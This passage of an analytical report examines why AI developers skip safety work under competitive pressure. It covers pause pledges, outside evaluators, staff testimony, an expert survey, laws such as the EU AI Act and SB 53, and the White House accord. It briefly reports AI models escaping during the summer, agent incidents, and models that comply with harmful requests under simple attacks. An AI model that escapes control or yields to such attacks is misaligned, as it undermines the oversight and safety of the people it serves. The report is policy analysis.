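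The essay proposes three steps that depend on rivals to different degrees. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Shared safety standards and limits on speed would require other companies in democratic countries to join, and some forms of coordination would need government help because they raise legal problems. A global arrangement would also require authoritarian governments to take part. Amodei wrote that democracies acting alone could slow down by no more than their lead over China.

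In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms hold back only if each can see that the other has slowed. Evaluators inside the companies would let them see this, but evaluators alone don't slow development. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure came from METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, keeping its promise of openness.

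Altman's statement came with fewer conditions. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", while acknowledging that monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The company also put off its stock market listing, citing its safety work.

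By early December, the companies had done the following:

| Company | September position | What it depended on | Action by December 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit evaluators and slow the frontier | Nothing for evaluators; rivals and governments for common limits | Evaluators at work, training delayed to January, 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Slow down and admit evaluators too | No need to wait for legislation | Second training pause, agreements with four assessors |
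| Google DeepMind | Support for the direction | Details still to settle | Agreement to hire outside auditors |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Agreement with Amodei | No conditions given | Agreement to hire outside auditors |

OpenAI signed its four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with further steps due in January. The hiring follows the White House accord, so it isn't purely voluntary. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were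 discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's essay, after a proposal by Hassabis in July.

Some supporters of slowing down also saw benefits in competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but still credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

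### Stated reasons and likely motives

A company that wants to drop an expensive promise can blame its rivals, and outsiders can rarely check whether it would have kept the promise without them. Calls for restraint can also be self-serving. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. A leader loses less than a laggard if everyone slows down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their calls would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic's training delay partly answers that challenge, since no law required it.

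Careful behaviour can also bring commercial rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's strategy, but some dates fit it. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's first, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Copying can also spread weaker promises, because each company that makes its safeguards conditional on what rivals do gives the others less reason to keep theirs unconditional.

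Anthropic's appendix will eventually allow a better test of the company's motives. If every close rival could show strong protections and Anthropic still didn't match them, competition would no longer explain why Anthropic's protections were weaker.

### Why so few cases involve laggards

Nearly all of these decisions came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the most capable models and publish the most about themselves. Leading developers evidently skip safety work too, but these decisions don't show whether laggards skip more. Only companies that promise to pause or publish safety reports can be recorded as breaking that promise or publishing late. Tests finished on time also don't make news, so the known lapses can't be used to calculate how often any developer lapses. Grok 4's late model card is the only reporting lapse here from a company outside the top three in the AI Safety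 Index, and a single case can't show that being behind caused it.

The cases give better evidence of how laggards affect leaders. A laggard can make a leader hurry without overtaking it. Amodei would support American companies slowing down only as far as their lead over China allows. On that view, each gain by a Chinese developer reduces the time available for alignment work. Cheaper products add commercial pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that leading companies must keep customers from moving to open-weight models while justifying enormous investments.

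Two companies with less capable models explained their objections in public, and neither argued that safety work cost too much. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because it would let a few powerful companies from one country write the rules while exempt from competition law. Mistral, responding to its failing grade in the AI Safety Index, told Axios that businesses using its open-weight models could add the controls they needed, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what was safe was itself a risk. A lagging developer that would welcome a rule binding everyone may still oppose one written by its strongest competitors.

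## Surveys and testimony about safety culture

A truce among AI developers would get skipped safety work done only if the developers think that work is worth doing.

Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $100 billion, and the developer believes that a technique cuts the chance of one by a percentage point. The technique is worth $1 billion to that developer. Applying it costs $200 million, but the delay would also lose the developer $2 billion of business to rivals, so it skips the technique. If the rivals accepted the same delay, it would go ahead. Another developer believes that the technique cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point. It values the technique at $100 million and skips it whether or not rivals accept the delay. Changing that decision would take better evidence of the danger, a cheaper technique or a legal requirement.

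### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, explained OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour differently. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff do understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect no rival to act as responsibly as they would. If Coxon is right, a truce would change Anthropic's behaviour more than OpenAI's. But *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he also accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

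Few critics have worked inside both companies. However, Coxon's post, partly reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), describes three years of research on pretraining, the main stage of building a model's abilities. Coxon was therefore not on the safety staff and may have seen little of how the companies chose which safety work to do.

Two safety researchers who still work at Anthropic supported parts of the account. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and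 is not clearly on track to get one. Companies cannot adopt a technique that nobody has invented, even if they change their minds or agree to a truce, though a truce could allow more time to invent it.

Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. In Nolan's summary, more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. If so, a race would produce some alignment by itself, as Rinehart argues. Both companies had paused some training after the summer's escapes. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a much more powerful model.

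Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. He wrote in a letter that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not blame rivals in the letter. In January, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason, and Beiermeister denied the allegation. The dispute over the feature concerned its effect on users, so it provides little evidence about alignment work.

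People who resign publicly are probably more alarmed than their colleagues, and those who stay may have shares and careers to protect. Testimony from either group can show that some insiders see a race, but not how many do.

### What 272 experts concluded

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people in 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and an open form. Each needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

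The panel considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which for 68 of them included this one. They gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments did nothing beyond what they already do. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

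The estimate fell to about 7% with "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures, a cut of more than half, compared with a cut of about 44% for dangerous capabilities. The panel may think the risk from races is unusually easy to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues didn't define the countermeasures, so each expert could have imagined different ones.

When the whole panel picked its three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. People who study races evidently worry about them more than other AI experts do. This may be because they know more about races, or because people tend to study what already worries them. The researchers also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

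The panel rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. It gave AI users and the wider public 2 or 3 for responsibility but rated them the most vulnerable, while it rated developers only moderately to highly vulnerable. The experts therefore expect most of the prevention to come from organisations that would bear less of the harm, which is the externality described earlier.

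Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel why developers leave techniques unused, so these ratings don't explain it. In their discussion, they argue that a developer who slows down becomes less competitive while society gets the benefit, but the panel did not rate that argument. They support it partly by citing Armstrong and colleagues' race model and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, so it is not independent confirmation of either. Only nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies, and the rest were mostly judging those companies from outside.

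Panellists disagreed about how strong the pressure is. One expected companies to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable, as the panellist believed car and chemical companies had done. Another thought the industry could easily reduce the pressure, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurance company through which members would police one another. A third pointed out that recklessness at any AI company endangers the employees of all the others. These are single opinions, but the second suggests that developers could agree to ease the pressure without waiting for a government.

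### Who can stop a release

Safety inside a company depends heavily on whether a worried employee can get risky work stopped. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on this for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The scores below measure how well each company protects staff who report problems, based on 29 criteria.

| Company | Authority over releases | Protection for staff, out of 10 | Leaders' stated view of catastrophic risk |
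|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A named officer oversees the safety framework | 5.7 | Dario Amodei: about a 25% chance |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear who could overrule executives | 5.6 | Demis Hassabis: as serious as climate change |
| OpenAI | Leaders can overrule the safety advisory group | 5.4 | Sam Altman: potentially catastrophic, but calmer in tone since 2023 |
| Meta | Board has no stated power over releases | 4.7 | Mark Zuckerberg: more concerned with present risks |
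| xAI | Nobody named | 1.0 | Elon Musk: a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | 0.5 | Rarely discussed |
| Mistral | No published framework | 0.5 | Arthur Mensch: warnings are often "distraction tactics" |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | 0.0 | Chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Z.ai | No published framework | 0.0 | Chief executive signed a call to ban superintelligence for now |

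The protection scores partly measure disclosure, because the Institute gave a company zero on any criterion for which it found no information. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions about protections. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy, but the Institute could not find a public copy.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee that staff are treated well. The Institute's reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. Meta, for example, won an emergency ruling that bars a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company and fines her $50,000 for each breach. The Institute found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that their staff are treated well or that they have no safe way to complain.

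Outsiders know little about the size of safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named theirs in the survey but gave no headcounts. Only Z.ai gave one, reporting more than ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around the model's refusals. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company didn't answer the survey, so it may have safety staff they didn't know about.

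Leaders and laggards differ less in who has final authority. No company in the table clearly gives anyone outside top management the power to stop a release. OpenAI also reported having no written policy that requires it to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. So in most of these companies, whether alignment work gets done depends heavily on what a few executives believe and how much pressure they feel.

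### What leaders say they believe

The leaders who express the most concern about AI do not always run the most careful companies, which suggests that disbelief in the risk is not the main reason for skipping safety work. Musk is the clearest example. He has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, yet xAI got an F for existential safety. In 2024 he supported a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed. Rivalry could explain both the grade and his support for the bill, since a developer under pressure might neglect safety and still want a rule that binds everyone. But weak management could also explain the neglect, and in that case easing the rivalry would not fix it.

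Mistral fits the disbelief explanation better. Mensch, its chief executive, has called the pursuit of human-level AI "pseudo-religious" and said there is little scientific evidence for existential risk, including for the claim that language models can help make biological weapons. He also argues that large companies exaggerate the danger to get regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is a smaller competitor, so it has a commercial reason to take this view, just as a leading company may gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful. Tests for dangerous abilities would be better evidence than either side's statements, but the Institute found none from Mistral.

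Z.ai has expressed concern about advanced AI but taken limited action. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In the survey, the company said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing so fast. It had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its flagship model. However, it reported that in the past year it had rehearsed an emergency and practised withdrawing a model worldwide within 12 hours. A small developer might reasonably choose such measures because they cost little and also protect its business.

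DeepSeek's silence about AI risks is weak evidence that the company doesn't believe in them. Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told the company not to speak to the media without approval, and one DeepSeek researcher has publicly warned that AI could be dangerous for society.

### A precaution that Boeing left out

Huamani and Chan quote Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, as saying that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. Even in aviation, however, a manufacturer that had fallen behind a rival left out a known precaution.

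In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling aircraft. Boeing responded nine months later with the 737 MAX. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Comparing two sensors is a standard way to catch a faulty one, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both after crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

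In its September 2020 report, the US House transportation committee found both commercial pressure and mistaken beliefs at Boeing. Competition with the A320neo pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

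Because Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, the second sensor looked unnecessary. Staff under pressure at an AI developer that is trying to catch up may likewise come to sincerely believe that a test or a monitor adds nothing. In the example of the $100 million technique, the race might have caused the low estimate of the technique's value. A truce would remove the pressure but leave the mistaken estimate in place, so someone without a stake in the schedule would still have to check it.

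The comparison with Boeing is limited because aviation had a regulator and long experience of sensor failures, whereas nobody has an equally well-proven check for hidden goals in an AI model. Investigators also studied Boeing because its aircraft crashed, so the case can't show how often companies under pressure skip precautions without a disaster.

AI companies could survey their staff for the kind of warning Boeing received. In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who checked its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% reported possible undue pressure, and about 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The Future of Life Institute considers anonymous surveys of this kind good practice and wants at least 70% of staff to say they can raise safety concerns without fear. All nine AI companies assessed scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems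 work.

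## What laws and agreements have changed

A legal duty could make developers do alignment work even if they see no danger, but most laws on the subject are so new that there is little evidence yet on whether they change developers' behavior.

None of the main rules requires a specific alignment technique. Developers must test their models, reduce risks, publish documents or report accidents, but the rules mostly leave the method open. This flexibility is useful because techniques change fast. For example, a law in early 2025 that required Anthropic's original weapons filters would have locked in a design that the company replaced with a far cheaper one within a year. But the flexibility also leaves inspectors without a list of techniques to check.

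| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirements | Largest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties on general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
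| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds like California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
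| China's generative AI measures | Services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board oversight | None | First deadlines on December 31 |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring alignment work, because the developer of a covered model has to reduce its risks as well as describe them. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer whose framework promises little is less likely to violate it. The Midas Project relied on SB 53 when it complained about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but California's later lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

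### Which lagging developers fall below the thresholds

SB 53's main duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which exempts the developers most likely to be short of money. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of that threshold. A developer that small would still have to publish a basic report on any new model above the law's computing threshold, but the fines apply only to large developers. Alibaba Cloud would not be exempt, because the law also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

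A computing threshold can exempt a lagging developer that trains efficiently. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, the basis of its R1 reasoning model, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

A model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations is at a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. If better methods later let a developer match a 10²⁶-operation model with a tenth of the computing, the new model would fall outside California's law but be no less dangerous. The European Commission can partly close this gap by designating a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

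The thresholds are meant to spare small companies and developers of less dangerous models the fixed costs of testing, which is reasonable. A threshold based on a model's measured abilities would serve that purpose better, but developers would have to run the tests to find out whether the law required them.

China's measures have no size threshold. A technical standard that took effect there in 2024 required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. A national standard replaced it in 2025. Rules of this kind may help explain why recent Chinese models refuse most direct harmful requests but comply under simple attacks, since a developer can meet such targets without making refusals hard to defeat. This explanation fits only partly, because the standards deal heavily with political content and Western developers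 train their models to refuse without any such target.

### A year of European duties without penalties

The EU's legal duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them, so that year is a rough test of what a legal duty achieves without a penalty.

One duty was to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none. Writing a summary costs far less than testing a model for hidden goals, so this suggests that developers may also neglect more expensive obligations if nobody enforces them. But some developers may have withheld summaries because they feared copyright claims, and some summaries may not have been due, since models released before August 2025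 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duties on the riskiest models may have worked better. Developers have to tell the European Commission when they are building such a model. The Commission says its AI Office received information from developers during that year and held technical discussions meant to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but no published measurement compares the developers' practices before and after. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the Hugging Face break-in.

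Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now impose the fines, demand documents, test models itself and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

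Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was very cooperative, but that the AI Office's new questions assume that developers have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal skipped work that no document mentions.

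In September, after the incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman went further and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The only enforcement reported so far has been questions and warnings. A developer that ignores a formal question gets a second one before it risks a fine for not answering.

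Enforcement of the EU AI Act also depends on staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The fine affects leaders and laggards differently. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine of €15 million is 15% of a year's sales. But if the chance of that fine is 10%, avoiding it is worth only €1.5 million, which wouldn't pay for a €10 million testing programme. A leader with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of €600 million, so avoiding the same 10% chance is worth €60 million. Losing the European market may be the more serious threat to the smaller developer.

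### What deadlines have produced

Several safety frameworks appeared close to a deadline. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its first that month, and Google DeepMind updated an earlier one. xAI published its framework in August 2025, the month the EU's rules for AI developers began to apply. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it.

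Deadlines therefore seem to lead companies to write documents, even when the promise is voluntary, but they don't ensure that the documents contain much, as SaferAI's low grades show. The timing of a framework's release also doesn't show whether a law caused it, since a company may release one because its models have become more dangerous or because a rival has just published one.

### Why a European developer could come last

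Mistral got the lowest score in the 2026 AI Safety Index, although it is subject to European law and signed the EU's Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and its safety chapter describes how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta rejected the whole code. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed.

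Timing accounts for part of the result. The Index's evidence stopped on June 3, 2026, two months before the Commission could penalise anyone.

The strictest duties may also not have applied to Mistral's flagship, Mistral Large 3. It uses 41 billion parameters for each token, so by the same estimate as for DeepSeek, it would have needed training on more than 40 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers with no systemic-risk model may sign the safety chapter but don't have to, so a signature doesn't prove that a company has to run the tests.

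Confidentiality could also hide some of Mistral's work. Developers covered by the safety chapter send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to deal with the risks. The Index can give little credit for a document that only a regulator has read. But secrecy can't explain Mistral's poor results on outside benchmarks. The Act sets no minimum score on these benchmarks, so a company can comply and still sell a model that does badly on them.

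Signing the code is generally a poor predictor of a developer's score. xAI and Mistral, the two signatories outside the Index's top three, average 0.49, while the four companies that didn't sign (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) average 0.89. This is too few companies to suggest that signing does harm, but there is no evidence here that the code had helped weaker developers by June.

### The White House accord

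American companies made a broader promise on September 29, 2026, when the heads of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The companies were SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
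2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

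Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the Trump AI accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the EU's code, so the missing signatures are weak evidence that they object to safety commitments.

The September text contained no dates. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan lists from a White House statement. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so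 a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside has judged its safeguards.

The accord calls for measures that some lagging developers appeared to lack, such as a safety team at xAI and board oversight of releases at Meta. If both companies have a working team and committee by February, the accord will probably be part of the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to admit outside evaluators, so their new hires will be weaker evidence of its effect.

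Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral are outside the accord. In September, Elon Musk proposed a way to include some foreign rivals. As Rubio-Licht describes it, leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" would test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise to do this, but they would also have a reason to find fault and a chance to learn one another's secrets.

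### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Hiring an auditor helps only if the company fixes what the auditor finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies do this. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

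The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 findings concerned significant risks. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

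These figures probably understate how much companies fix, because the study couldn't count repairs that a company made quietly or announced without crediting the evaluator. For example, if xAI strengthened Grok's biology safeguards because of outside tests but never said so, the improvement would not count. The study still shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning led to a change, so customers and regulators can't easily reward the companies that respond.

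*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff and inspect confidential information, including training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions. Audits would cover the whole company, including models that only employees use. Such an audit might have caught the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, which an evaluation of its public models could have missed.

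The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. The second gives auditors more access and has them examine more of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

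Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI to include systems up to a year behind the best. CAISI's estimates put both Z.ai and DeepSeek within that year, so both would qualify for at least a basic audit. A lighter audit costs a lagging developer less, but it would rely more on the word of companies that publish little. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. They propose a body to supervise the auditors and rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and might gain business from such a scheme.

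### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal with support from both parties and from OpenAI, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change a company's behaviour unless other rules make the company fix the problems they find.

Whether a bill covers lagging developers depends largely on how it defines a frontier developer. A definition limited to the few most capable models would exclude a company six months behind, even if its model had the same capabilities that had worried regulators in the leaders' models six months earlier. A definition based on a fixed level of danger would cover laggards once their models reached it. Neither definition would make a foreign developer that did no business in the United States accept an evaluator.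 By early December, Congress had not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI.

### Do rules punish the careful?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it burdens responsible companies while reckless ones ignore it. Whether this happens depends on what the regulator checks. Suppose proper testing costs €50 million a year and the paperwork €2 million. A careful developer already does the testing, so a new law adds €2 million to its costs. If inspectors verify the tests, a careless developer has to pay €52 million and loses most of the advantage it had from skipping them. If inspectors read only the paperwork, the careless developer also pays €2 million and keeps its advantage.

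The European Commission tries to favour developers that sign the EU's code by promising them less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code set Europe "down the wrong path", but it is still bound by the law and must prove its compliance another way.

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a covered model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so moving abroad doesn't provide an exemption. A developer can avoid the Act by leaving the EU market, which is easier for a laggard. Suppose compliance costs €5 million a year. A small developer that earns €4 million a year in profit from European customers before that cost would do better to leave, while a leader that earns €800 million would stay. The small developer's exit would make Europeans safer only if they couldn't get its model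 some other way.

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk. Enforcing those duties after an open-weight release is much harder, because a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator could still fine the developer or order companies to stop offering the model, but that would matter little to a developer with no European business.

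China's rules leave much of this gap open because they focus on services offered to the public inside the country. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights but has evidently judged the risk acceptable so far. Open releases bring Chinese developers attention and investment, and they put pressure on expensive American products. Companies also change their release policies on their own. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, most likely for business reasons, then returned to open releases with Qwen 3.8.

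Webster thinks being behind may make Chinese officials more relaxed. If the leading American models are about six months ahead, Americans will probably meet any new danger first, and Beijing may expect to have time to block a release or require protections. This could work if the danger appeared quickly in an American model, but it would fail if the danger took longer than six months to appear, because by then the Chinese model would already be on other people's computers.
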